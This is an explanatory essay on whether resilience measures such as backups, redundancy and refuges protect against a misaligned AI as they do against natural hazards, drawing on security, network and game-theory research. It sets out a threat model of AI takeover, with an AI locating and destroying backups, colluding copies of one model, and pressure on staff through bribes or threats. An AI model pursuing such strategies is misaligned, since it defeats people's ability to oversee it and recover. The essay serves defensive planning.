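# Resilience against misaligned AI: how an intelligent adversary differs from a natural hazard

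## What is the argument that resilience fails against a hostile AI?

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to resist a shock, keep working through it, recover and adapt. Examples of resilience measures include a hospital's emergency generator and a bank's backup of its records in another city. Engineers and governments designed most such measures for storms, earthquakes, epidemics and equipment failures. Researchers now ask how much these measures would help against a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

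Some people argue that resilience would help little or not at all against a hostile AI. Backups survive an earthquake if they are kept outside the area it hits, but a capable AI with a reason to keep people from recovering could find the backups and destroy them too. The argument is older than modern AI and owes much to computer security, where designers have faced intelligent opponents for decades. How strong it is depends on what the AI can do and on which of three different conclusions people draw from it.

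### What resilience consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts resilience measures by four functions. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it comes. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal operation afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage.

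Their cyberattack examples illustrate all four. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, makes break-ins rarer (resistance). If an attacker gets in anyway, operators who have divided their network into segments can isolate the infected part while backup machines carry on the critical work (absorption). They then rebuild from backups stored offline, so they don't need to pay a ransom (recovery). Afterwards they report the incident to a qualified body, which applies the lessons to later defences (adaptation). Much of this depends on redundancy, which means keeping more copies of something than the system needs so that it still works if some are lost.

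The functions overlap, and a weak one can stop a strong one from working well. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work for AI, and they took their examples from precedents that did not involve AI. Their table of examples has entries for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and for fraud and manipulation, all cases in which people use AI as a tool. It has no separate entry for an AI that acts against people on its own initiative. The closest item is a general one about designs that keep a person in the loop so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly.

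### Blind hazards, evolving hazards and planners

A blind hazard is a source of harm, such as an earthquake or a storm, whose timing and course do not depend on the defences against it. Raising a sea wall does not make the next storm arrive sooner or divert it to an unprotected harbour. Engineers can therefore estimate the danger from past records, and a wall that has held against ten storms of a given size will probably hold against the next.

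Bacteria that become resistant to a drug are a harder case, because here the defence does change the threat. Mutations arise whether or not anyone uses the drug. The drug kills the susceptible cells, the few resistant ones multiply, and eventually the drug stops working. But this process has no foresight. Natural selection cannot favour a mutation today for its usefulness against a drug that a hospital will introduce next year, and the cells have to survive every intermediate step on the way to resistance. Doctors exploit this by giving several drugs at once, since a cell would then need several rare mutations together to survive.

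An adversarial optimizer is an agent that pursues a goal against opposition and chooses its actions by predicting how the defences will respond. It can prepare against a defence that nobody has used yet, and it can follow a plan whose first ten steps gain it nothing. Burglars, fraudsters and armies are adversarial optimizers of limited ability. Some threats fit more than one category. For example, a computer worm spreads much like a pathogen once released, but the person who wrote it may have planned around the antivirus software.

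In the middle of the twentieth century, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used two devils to distinguish nature from an intelligent opponent. The Augustinian devil stands for disorder and for human weakness in the face of it. A scientist may need every available resource to work out how it behaves, but it will not then change its behavior to thwart the scientist. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs, hides its policy, and switches to a new one as soon as the other side begins to see through the old. Wiener thought a physicist can fail for years and still succeed through one good day, because nature does not adapt to the physicist's methods in the meantime. A chess player loses through one bad move, because an alert opponent is waiting for it. Wiener added that scientists' habit of trusting their opponent's honesty makes them easy victims in war and politics.

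*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes the problem an intelligent adversary poses in engineering. It examines cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of some two to five messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Despite being so short, published protocols contained errors that nobody noticed for twelve years in one case and seventeen in another. The paper attributes the difficulty to an opponent who can alter messages at will. Designing for such an opponent is in effect programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, which the paper calls Satan's computer. The milder counterpart is Murphy's computer, which goes wrong through random errors and mistakes, as Schneier explains in his foreword to *Security Engineering*.

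An example from Anderson and Needham shows how protecting a system against accidents differs from protecting it against an attacker. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The encryption held, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal used a card-writing machine to put someone else's account number on his own card, then typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. A scratched or worn strip would hardly ever have produced that result, so years of smooth running would have given the bank no warning. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters, which found that most security failures came from oversights in design and management, and that attackers rarely tried to break the cipher itself.

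They still thought defence was possible. The bank moved to fully online checking, and several of the faulty protocols needed only a small fix, such as naming the parties in each message. But these fixes came after the failures, and the bank had survived to make its own. Nobody can count on a second attempt against an AI that can prevent recovery.

### The five premises

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg applied the distinction to human survival in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Setting aside sheer bad luck as too unlikely, they described three ways a catastrophe could directly kill everyone. It might be everywhere at once, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere. People might carry it with them, like a virus. Or an agent might set out to reach everybody, which they call agency risk. Under agency risk, the attacker can anticipate plans for survival and respond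 to them. One of their five worked examples is an AI that, after learning unexpectedly fast, kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Motive: the AI pursues a goal that human recovery would threaten.
2. Knowledge: it can learn what the defences are.
3. Reach: it can get at them, through networks, through people or by physical means.
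4. Timing: it can choose its moment and strike the defences together.
5. Speed: the defenders cannot adapt quickly enough to replace what they have lost.

If all five hold, the backups, stockpiles and recovery plans go down in the same attack as everything else.

An AI with almost any ambitious goal would have a reason to stop people from recovering, even if it didn't hate them, because people who recovered could switch it off, take away its computers or build a rival to it. An AI without this motive might still cause a disaster, as a badly programmed chemical plant might, but nothing would steer the damage towards the backups, so planners could treat it as a large blind hazard. The motive also comes in degrees. An AI that needs to stop people from rebuilding an industrial civilisation has no obvious reason to hunt down a fishing village, so some people might survive a defeat with no prospect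 of reversing it.

An attacker who knows a system can choose which parts to destroy. In *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018), Linkov and Kott, two researchers at United States Army laboratories, describe networks in which a few nodes have very many connections, such as the Web and the power grid. These networks withstand the random loss of nodes better than more evenly connected ones do, but they are more vulnerable to an attacker who removes the best-connected nodes. Linkov and Kott also expect malicious software to try to find and destroy any program whose job is to repair the network, so they want the repair program to have camouflage and some ability to defend itself. An AI that didn't know the defences would have to guess at targets or try to destroy everything, and a reserve it didn't know about would fare about as well as it would in an earthquake.

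Knowing about a safeguard is of little use to an attacker who cannot reach it, but reaching it can be easier than designers expect. Satellite television companies cut off customers who had stopped paying by broadcasting a message that instructed the decoder to disable the customer's card. Anderson and Needham report that pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this particular message. The safeguard depended on equipment in the pirate's possession, and an off-switch would have the same defect if its command travelled through computers that an AI controls. Safeguards that stay out of reach keep their value, such as an offline copy in a vault, a valve with a hand wheel, or a refuge, meaning a shelter or isolated community intended to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe.

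Two data centres a thousand kilometres apart will almost never burn down on the same night by chance, but an attacker can make it happen. Redundancy calculations that treat the failures as independent therefore underestimate the risk. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared weakness or event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. An AI that can choose when to attack may also wait until it expects to win. But if it cannot wait, because its operators are about to replace it, or if it has to attack targets one after another, the defenders get a warning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that people have more chances to intervene when damage builds up over many steps, and that an early response does far more than a late one when the damage grows exponentially.

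An AI that had defeated every existing plan would still face people who can improvise, so the argument needs the premise that the AI acts too fast for them to adapt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that how fast is too fast depends on both sides, because progress in technology and institutions can speed up the response as well as the threat. Linkov and Kott include time in their measure of resilience. If two systems suffer equal damage, the more resilient is the one that performs better after a given period. If the defenders can adapt in time, the conflict continues after the first attack, and the AI has to keep predicting the actions of people who now know about it.

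The argument needs five premises to hold at once, but four of them concern the AI's abilities, which would tend to rise together. An AI good enough at planning and deception to uncover the defences would probably also be better at reaching them, timing the attack and outpacing the response. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and all were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only about 33 per cent. Treating them as independent therefore understates the danger from a very capable AI and may overstate it for a weak one.

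In the extreme case, an AI would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The premises about ability are then true almost by definition, and the argument becomes nearly circular, because an AI that can overcome every defence can overcome backups. The substantive questions are whether any AI could gain such an advantage and how capable it would have to be. The takeover threshold is the level of capability an AI would need to defeat the defences that exist at a given time. Since the threshold depends on those defences, better resilience could raise it.

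### Three conclusions of different strength

The most cautious conclusion, which Linkov and Kott reach with human hackers in mind, is that resilience helps less against an adversary than against a blind hazard. They warn that resilience suffers if the adversary tailors his methods to defeating absorption and recovery and has the capabilities to do so. They advise designers to study the adversary's likely tactics and test their recovery measures with war games and game theory.

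Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are cautious too. They write only that agency "may make it easier" to get through the last layer of defence, and their formula helps to pin down what "worth less" could mean. They express the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe despite the response, and e the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. (They reserve the word "resilience" for whatever keeps e low, a narrower sense than the four functions.) Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. Money should therefore go where it can buy the most halvings, and a factor close to 100 per cent is usually a poor candidate. Their example is a large asteroid. Once it causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global,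 so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and on securing food production and leave g alone.

Some invented figures show how the formula applies to AI. Suppose c is 0.1 and g is 0.5 for both a blind hazard and a hostile AI. For the blind hazard, suppose e is 0.02 and a network of refuges would halve it, so the risk of extinction falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. For the AI, which can search for the refuges, suppose e is 0.9 and the same refuges reduce it only to 0.88, so the risk falls from 4.5 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The refuges cut the risk from the AI by only about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the blind hazard, but they remove twice as much risk in absolute terms because the AI posed a much larger risk to begin with. A small proportional effect therefore does not by itself make the spending a waste, but the same money might do more for prevention or response,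 where halving the risk could be easier.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still see value in resilience, the last layer of defence, even for agency risk. They recommend spreading a sufficiently large budget over prevention, response and resilience. Isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always staffed are among the measures they say might help against a deliberate attacker.

A bolder conclusion is that resilience is worth little against AI above some level of capability. The five premises support this conclusion best, since it applies only where the AI has the abilities they describe. It is also the one that matters for warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give such a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, so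 their thesis does not require that every AI with bad goals would win.

The boldest conclusion, that resilience is worth nothing against any misaligned AI, is mistaken because misalignment concerns an AI's goals and implies nothing about its ability. A sub-decisive adversary, a hostile AI that can do serious harm but is below the takeover threshold, might shut down a port or wipe a hospital's records, and offline copies and practised repair crews could then help a great deal. People easily move from the second conclusion to this one because they often say "misaligned AI" when they mean a misaligned superintelligence. Talk of total victory or total failure also leaves out partial takeover, in which an AI holds some computers, institutions, infrastructure or territory while people keep the rest. The formula for p doesn't cover that outcome, since it counts only extinction.

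### The view that resilience works whatever the threat

Scholars of national-security law have argued nearly the opposite. They favor resilience largely because it is relatively threat-neutral. A measure that protects against one danger tends to protect against others, whoever or whatever causes them. American policy has long used the word this way. A 2013 presidential directive on critical infrastructure defined resilience to cover deliberate attacks, accidents and natural events alike.

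Their best example is Ukraine. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian parliament changed the law to allow critical data to be stored in the cloud, and the government then moved important databases to servers abroad, notably in Poland. The government kept working despite Russian attacks on data sites inside Ukraine. The copies would have been just as useful after a fire or a flood.

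Supporters of this view also argue that resilience requires only domestic changes, which a country can make on its own, whereas deterrence works only if it changes an enemy's mind. They add that people who disagree about which threats are real can still agree on backups. They also worry that planning around one threat makes defences too narrow, as when a rule against deepfakes misses video doctored with cruder tools.

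The political points mostly apply to AI too. Two ministers who disagree about whether an AI could ever turn hostile can both vote to keep an offline copy of the land register. The Ukrainian example is weaker support than it looks, because Russia could not reach the data partly for political reasons that might not matter to an AI. Russia had a motive to attack the data and presumably knew it had gone abroad, but firing a missile at a server in Poland would have meant attacking a NATO member. Advocates of threat-neutral resilience concede that every extra copy abroad gives attackers another target, and that distance does not necessarily protect against an attack that spreads through global networks. For some functions, they would rather keep manual controls or paper records.

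Linkov and Kott want designers to consider what the likely adversary can do and how he operates, while the threat-neutral school warns against having a particular attacker in mind. Anderson and Needham's method partly satisfies both. They give their imaginary attacker, Charlie, no particular identity, but assume that he controls the network and can change any message on it. They then ask whether the protocol still does its job. Recovery planners could likewise assume that an unknown opponent has read the plan and can get into every machine with an internet connection, then check which functions would still recover.

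Offline copies that pass such a test should also survive most burst pipes and power cuts, as long as they are not all stored in the same place. But surviving those hazards is no evidence that copies would pass the test. The two kinds of preparation also sometimes conflict. Keeping a store of spare transformers secret makes it safer from an attacker, but a repair crew that doesn't know about the store can't use it after a storm.

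## Why can backups that survive accidents fail under deliberate attack?

A small calculation shows how much the safety of backups depends on their failures being independent.

### Ten backup sites

Suppose a country keeps copies of its land register at ten sites and can rebuild the whole register from any one of them. Suppose also that each site has a 0.2 chance of failing in a given year through fire, flood or worn-out disks, independently of the others. The chance of losing all ten that year is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Each extra site divides the risk of losing the register by five, so its safety comes almost entirely from the number of copies rather than the reliability of any one site.

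If all ten sites run the same backup software, and each year there is a 0.01 chance that a fault in it wipes every copy, the total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. That is about 100,000 times the earlier figure, and an eleventh site would barely reduce it. Suppose instead that five of the sites run different software, and each program has its own independent 0.01 chance of a fatal fault. The country then loses everything only if both groups of five fail, which lowers the risk to about one in 9,400 without adding any sites.

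Nuclear engineers have long treated this kind of common-cause failure as a problem in its own right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that a raised potential for common-cause failure often accounts for much of the risk that a safety lapse creates. NRC guidance identifies the components in danger by grouping those with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A planner could group the ten sites in the same way, and also by who holds the administrator passwords. But the guidance also warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. The 0.01 in the example is the most important figure and also the hardest to estimate.

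An attacker changes the numbers again. Say it finds each site with probability 0.7 and destroys every site it finds. The chance that all ten are lost is 0.7¹⁰, about 3 per cent. Extra copies still help, but each one now cuts the risk by 30 per cent instead of 80, and the country would need about 45 sites to get back to one in ten million. Better concealment could achieve more. If it lowered the attacker's chance of finding each site from 0.7 to 0.5, the risk with ten sites would fall to about one in 1,000. (How to divide a budget between hiding sites and guarding them is a separate problem.)

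This calculation still understates the risk, because it treats the ten searches as independent. An attacker who has found one site will often learn something about the others from an invoice, a delivery schedule or a shared login. In the worst case, one flaw exposes all ten. If the attacker has an even chance of finding such a flaw, and otherwise has to search site by site, the probability that the country loses everything is 52.0 per cent with nine sites and 51.4 per cent with ten.

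| Chance of losing every copy, by number of copies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | practically 0 |
| Accidents plus a shared weakness | 21% | 5% | 1.03% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Attacker who must find each site | 70% | 49% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Attacker with an even chance of one flaw that opens all | 85% | 75% | 58% | 51% | 50% |

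The software could be identical in the second and fourth rows. Its fatal flaw had a 1 per cent chance of causing trouble by accident and a 50 per cent chance under attack, because the attacker was looking for it. A failure rate estimated from years of accidents may be a very poor guide to the rate under attack.

Stored data is also unusually easy to protect, since one surviving copy restores the rest. A surviving hospital or power station can't restore the ones that were destroyed. If the ten sites were hospitals, the same attacker would leave three standing on average, which is too few to treat all the patients the ten had served.

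### Attacks on networks

In a power grid or a computer network, losing one site can also cut off undamaged ones. Linkov and Kott's point about highly connected nodes rests on this. The best-known experiment on it is by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined randomly chosen nodes, so most nodes had roughly four. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few hubs with a great many links and a large number of nodes with very few, a pattern physicists call scale-free.

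The team then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the network with hubs, randomly deleting 5 per cent of the nodes did not change the average path length, because most nodes have few links and random deletions almost always hit those. When the team deleted the most connected 5 per cent instead, the average path length doubled. Once the team had deleted about 18 per cent in this way, the network broke into small, disconnected pieces.

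They repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a network under one administration, such as an Internet provider's. Deleting 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect, even though this was far above the 0.33 per cent rate at which real routers failed. Deleting the best-connected 2.5 per cent, around 155 nodes, more than tripled the average path length between nodes, and deleting about 3 per cent broke the network into disconnected pieces.

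Spreading links evenly across a network reduces an attacker's advantage over chance but doesn't remove it. The paper reported that the evenly connected network coped about equally well with random and targeted deletion, breaking up after losing 28 per cent of its nodes, but this finding needs correcting. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by two of the same researchers, random deletion breaks up such a network once the fraction 1 − 1/k of its nodes has gone, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that is 75 per cent. Targeted deletion breaks the network much sooner.

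Engineers objected that the Internet does not look like the model. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examined Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, whose operators published exact details of its equipment. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities and had no hubs. This is partly because a router can handle only so much traffic per second, so one with hundreds of connections can give each of them very little. Network engineers put such routers at the edge, where they gather traffic from many slow users, and put routers with a few fast links in the middle. An attacker who destroyed the most connected router would cut off its local users and hardly anyone else.

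To show that counting links is not enough, Doyle and colleagues compared two small networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. One had its hubs at the centre, as in the scale-free model, and the other followed Abilene's design. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. The researchers then deleted routers one by one, each time choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage. The hub network was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network carried more traffic after substantial damage than the hub network did intact.

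Doyle and colleagues studied routers, while the map in the 2000 paper showed whole providers, so their work answers a slightly different claim. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, by some of the same researchers, addresses the provider map. It points out that the map's links represent business relationships, so it is hard to say what it would mean to "attack and disable" a node such as Sprintlink, a large provider with equipment in many places. The map also leaves out the routing software that detects a broken connection and looks for another path. This objection is convincing for physical attacks but weaker for an attacker who gets into a provider's control systems, because that attacker might well be able to disable the whole company at once.

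Doyle and colleagues describe an Internet that copes very well when parts disappear, whether through an accident or a bomb, because its designers planned for that, but copes badly when parts stay on and misbehave. Worms, viruses and floods of junk traffic exploit the same mechanisms that let the network deliver data so well despite damage. Someone who wanted to destroy ten backup sites would therefore do better to use the network to reach all ten than to cut the connections between them.

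### Machines that lie

Computer scientists have worked for more than forty years on systems that keep running when some of their parts misbehave. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic statement of the problem. In it, generals camped around an enemy city have to agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. The generals represent computers, and the traitors can represent computers that an attacker controls. A crashed computer only stops sending messages, while one controlled by an attacker can send "attack" to one machine and "retreat" to another.

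In standard settings, where a slow machine can look like a crashed one, a group needs 2f + 1 machines to reach agreement despite f crashes. A majority then always remains, and since any two majorities share at least one member, the group cannot split into two parts that decide differently. The group needs 3f + 1 machines if an attacker controls f of them. A group of ten can therefore survive four crashes but only three machines controlled by an attacker.

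The smallest case shows why guarding against traitors takes more backups than guarding against accidents. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack, so he has to attack whenever he sees these messages. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can defeat one liar by comparing what they heard and taking the majority. Lamport and colleagues extended the three-general result to larger groups by having each of the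 three generals simulate about a third of the larger group.

Protecting against traitors takes extra messages as well as extra machines. With ten machines and three possible traitors, the 1982 method can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to settle a single order. Later methods need far fewer, but all require more resources than protecting against crashes alone.

The guarantee also requires that messages between loyal machines arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that missing messages can be detected. Charlie, the attacker in Anderson and Needham's thought experiment, controls the network, so he could break all three conditions. Unforgeable signatures remove part of the difficulty. A lieutenant who holds two contradictory orders signed by the commander has proof of treason, and the loyal generals can then agree among themselves however many traitors there are. But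 agreement among the loyal machines is not always enough. Reliable computer systems typically run the same calculation on several machines and take the majority answer, so seven disloyal machines can outvote three loyal ones.

Lamport and colleagues noticed that a message's signature has to be stronger against an enemy than against a random fault. For random faults, they suggested multiplying the message, treated as a number, by a secret odd number, dividing by a large power of two, and using the remainder as the signature. A broken machine would produce a valid signature only by luck, and the designer can make that as unlikely as he wants. But an attacker who sees one signed message whose number is odd can easily calculate the secret. They wrote that if a "malicious intelligence" guides the faulty machine, the designer needs proper cryptography.

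When the attacker is a misaligned AI, the most important condition is the limit on the number of traitors, f. The guarantee holds only within this limit, and nothing in the protocol enforces it. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over each of ten machines. The chance that it takes over more than three, which defeats the guarantee, is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten run the same software and the same flaw lets the attacker into all of them, the chance is 5 per cent, the same as for a single machine.

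An AI that can compromise every copy leaves no loyal generals, and no protocol works without them. The AI might not have to break in, because if the ten machines all run copies of one misaligned model, they may turn traitor together in pursuit of the same goals. Designers can make this less likely by using different suppliers, operating systems and administrators, so that the attacker needs at least four separate successes. This helps less against a more capable attacker. One that succeeds against each machine with probability 0.7 will take at least four of the ten about 99 per cent of the time.

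The same success rate gave the attacker only about a 3 per cent chance of destroying all ten backups. The land register survives if one good copy remains, whereas the voting machines need seven honest members out of ten. An attacker could exploit this by altering the copies instead of destroying them, so that the defenders can't tell which one is right. The defence is to sign each copy and keep the signing key away from the machines that store the copies. A forged copy would then fail the signature check, and a single genuine one would again be enough.

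### Guards who become the weakness

Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more protection can even make a site less safe. He was writing about American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when emergency efforts to deploy more security forces had begun and experts were urging Congress to add still more guards and patrols. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary in *How a System Backfires*, the extra guards could backfire through common-mode error, social shirking or overcompensation.

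Common-mode error is another name for common-cause failure, and among guards the most obvious cause is an insider. Every new guard is one more person who might be working for the enemy. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Social shirking occurs when guards pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to notice any trouble. Overcompensation means that people who feel better protected take risks they would otherwise avoid.

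Hiding weapons in more places can create the same problem. In 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk, a website on nuclear policy, applied Sagan's argument to reports about Pakistan's nuclear weapons and worried about a possible second arsenal outside the normal depots. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy in one strike, but each new store needs guards, drivers and technicians who know where it is.

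In the land register example, where the attacker finds each site with probability 0.7, suppose that each site has five employees, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping the attacker, willingly or not. If any employee can give away every site, the risk of losing everything is about 19 per cent with five sites and falls to about 7 per cent with twelve. It then rises to nearly 10 per cent with twenty sites and 14 per cent with thirty, because thirty sites have 150 employees who could each give away all of them. One in a thousand may also be too low for an AI that could approach every employee at once with bribes, threats or forged instructions from their managers.

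Sagan's argument shows that added redundancy can reduce security, but not that it usually does. Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms by simulating the addition of guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of them, including common-mode error. Shirking and overcompensation depend on someone becoming careless, so they apply much less to an extra disk in a locked vault than to an extra guard.

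The insider problem depends mostly on how much one person can reveal. If each employee in the example knows about only one site, insiders raise the risk with ten sites only from 2.8 to 2.9 per cent, and each additional site still reduces the risk.

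## How should a defender prepare when the attacker can see the preparations?

A government that can't afford to fully protect all its sites should allocate its money differently depending on whether the danger comes from chance or from a strategic opponent, as Golany, Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Nature plays with dice* (2009). It should concentrate the money where each unit prevents the most damage on average if the danger comes from chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the danger comes from an opponent. Neither method gives the same result as the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

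### Three sites and one budget

Suppose an accident or attack would cause losses of 100, 80 and 60 at three sites. Accidents happen there with yearly probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the defender can remove 50 units of loss, divided among the sites in any way. Removing a unit at the third site reduces the expected yearly loss by 0.3, three times as much as at the others, so a defender worried only about accidents removes all 50 there. This lowers the expected yearly loss from 36 to 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 21.

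An attacker who sees this plan will strike the first site and cause a loss of 100, the same loss it could have caused if the defender had spent nothing.

To prepare for the attacker, the defender lowers the largest loss until it equals the second largest, then lowers both together until the money runs out. The first 20 units bring the first site down to 80, and the other 30, split evenly, bring both sites down to 65. The third site gets nothing because its loss of 60 is already below that. The largest loss the attacker can cause is now 65, but the expected loss from accidents has risen from 21 to 31.

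| Plan | Spending on the three sites | Expected loss from accidents | Worst loss from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 100 |
| Best against chance | 0, 0, 50 | 21 | 100 |
| In proportion to possible loss | 20.8, 16.7, 12.5 | 28.5 | 79.2 |
| Best against a strategist | 35, 15, 0 | 31 | 65 |

*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives the general rule. If b is the loss at a site before any spending, and each unit of spending there reduces the loss by a units, the defender spends (b − θ)/a at every site where b is above θ, which lowers the loss at each to θ. The defender chooses θ so that this spending uses up the whole budget; in the example, θ is 65.

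In this model, the attacker has to choose a target without seeing the defences. But the limit of 65 holds even if the attacker has read the plan, because attacking any other site would not cause a larger loss. An attacker who knew nothing of the plan could still cause an average loss of at least 65 by tossing a coin between the first two sites, however the defender had spent the money. So making the plan public does not make it less effective.

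This result depends on the attacker striking only one site. If it can strike two, the total loss is 130 under the strategic plan and 180 under the accident plan. If it can strike all three at once, the loss is 190 under either plan, so spreading the money doesn't help. The argument about a hostile AI rests on the assumption that it can strike the defences together, so the three-strike case may be the relevant one.

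Most governments build up defences over years, and a defender who can't move old defences may be stuck with a poor plan after adding a second kind. With a single kind of protection, a larger budget never requires the defender to take any away from a site that already has it, but with two kinds it can. In an example from Golany and colleagues, the defender has one unit of the first kind and puts it at the more valuable site. When two units of a second kind arrive, the worst-case loss is 0.68 if the first unit stays where it is and 0.4 if it moves to the other site.

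### The dispute over attack probabilities

The accident plan fails against an attacker because it uses fixed probabilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security nonetheless adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage a successful attack would do. The department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment covered 28 biological agents, and experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices.

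A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment and in 2008 advised the department not to use it until it had corrected the deficiencies. Some of these were mathematical mistakes. The committee's more basic objection was that the assessment treated a terrorist's decision as a random variable, a method suited to natural disasters. It held that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also thought that the first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the department could not reuse the same numbers for a second attack.

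In one of the alternatives the National Academies committee proposed, the defender invests, the attacker observes the investments and picks the most damaging response, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investments have made available. This suits recovery planning well because the last step is the recovery. The committee also saw a use for red teams, groups of people who play the enemy and try to win.

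*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends probabilistic methods. It argues that no single method is likely to be enough for so new a subject. Event trees, which break an attack into steps and give each a probability, remain useful in its view alongside game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. It also argues that all probabilities depend on the assessor's current knowledge, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural or engineered hazards in this respect.

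*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) disputes that last claim. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. It avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so it carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed. Their forecast would then come true, but a random ranking would also come true if the attacker followed it.

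Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do its own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would put everything into defending against B, saving 540,000 lives on average. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Four times in ten it learns that B will fail, and switches to A. Defending against both then saves 576,000 lives on average.

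Records of past attacks can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which type A attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent, which suggests strengthening the defences against A. The defender doesn't know that elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. If stronger defences against A lead attackers in either group to switch to B, they will succeed about twice as often. A log of failed break-ins by weak AI systems could mislead in the same way if more capable systems had so far chosen other targets.

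A long period without attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a patient attacker may be waiting for better odds. An attacker who waits for a 90 per cent chance of success will strike less often than one who settles for 50 per cent, but its attacks will usually succeed.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can give a probability to anything, including an enemy's choice, but the defender has to recalculate the probability of an attack for each plan. In the three-site example, an attack on the first site is certain under the accident plan, while under the strategic plan the attacker has no reason to prefer the first site to the second. A single list of attack probabilities therefore can't be used to compare the two plans. Ordinary probabilistic methods still work for the other parts of the problem, such as how often a pump fails or how far a disease spreads from a given release.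 The National Research Council's committee wanted models of the attacker's decisions in addition to event trees and probability theory, not in place of them.

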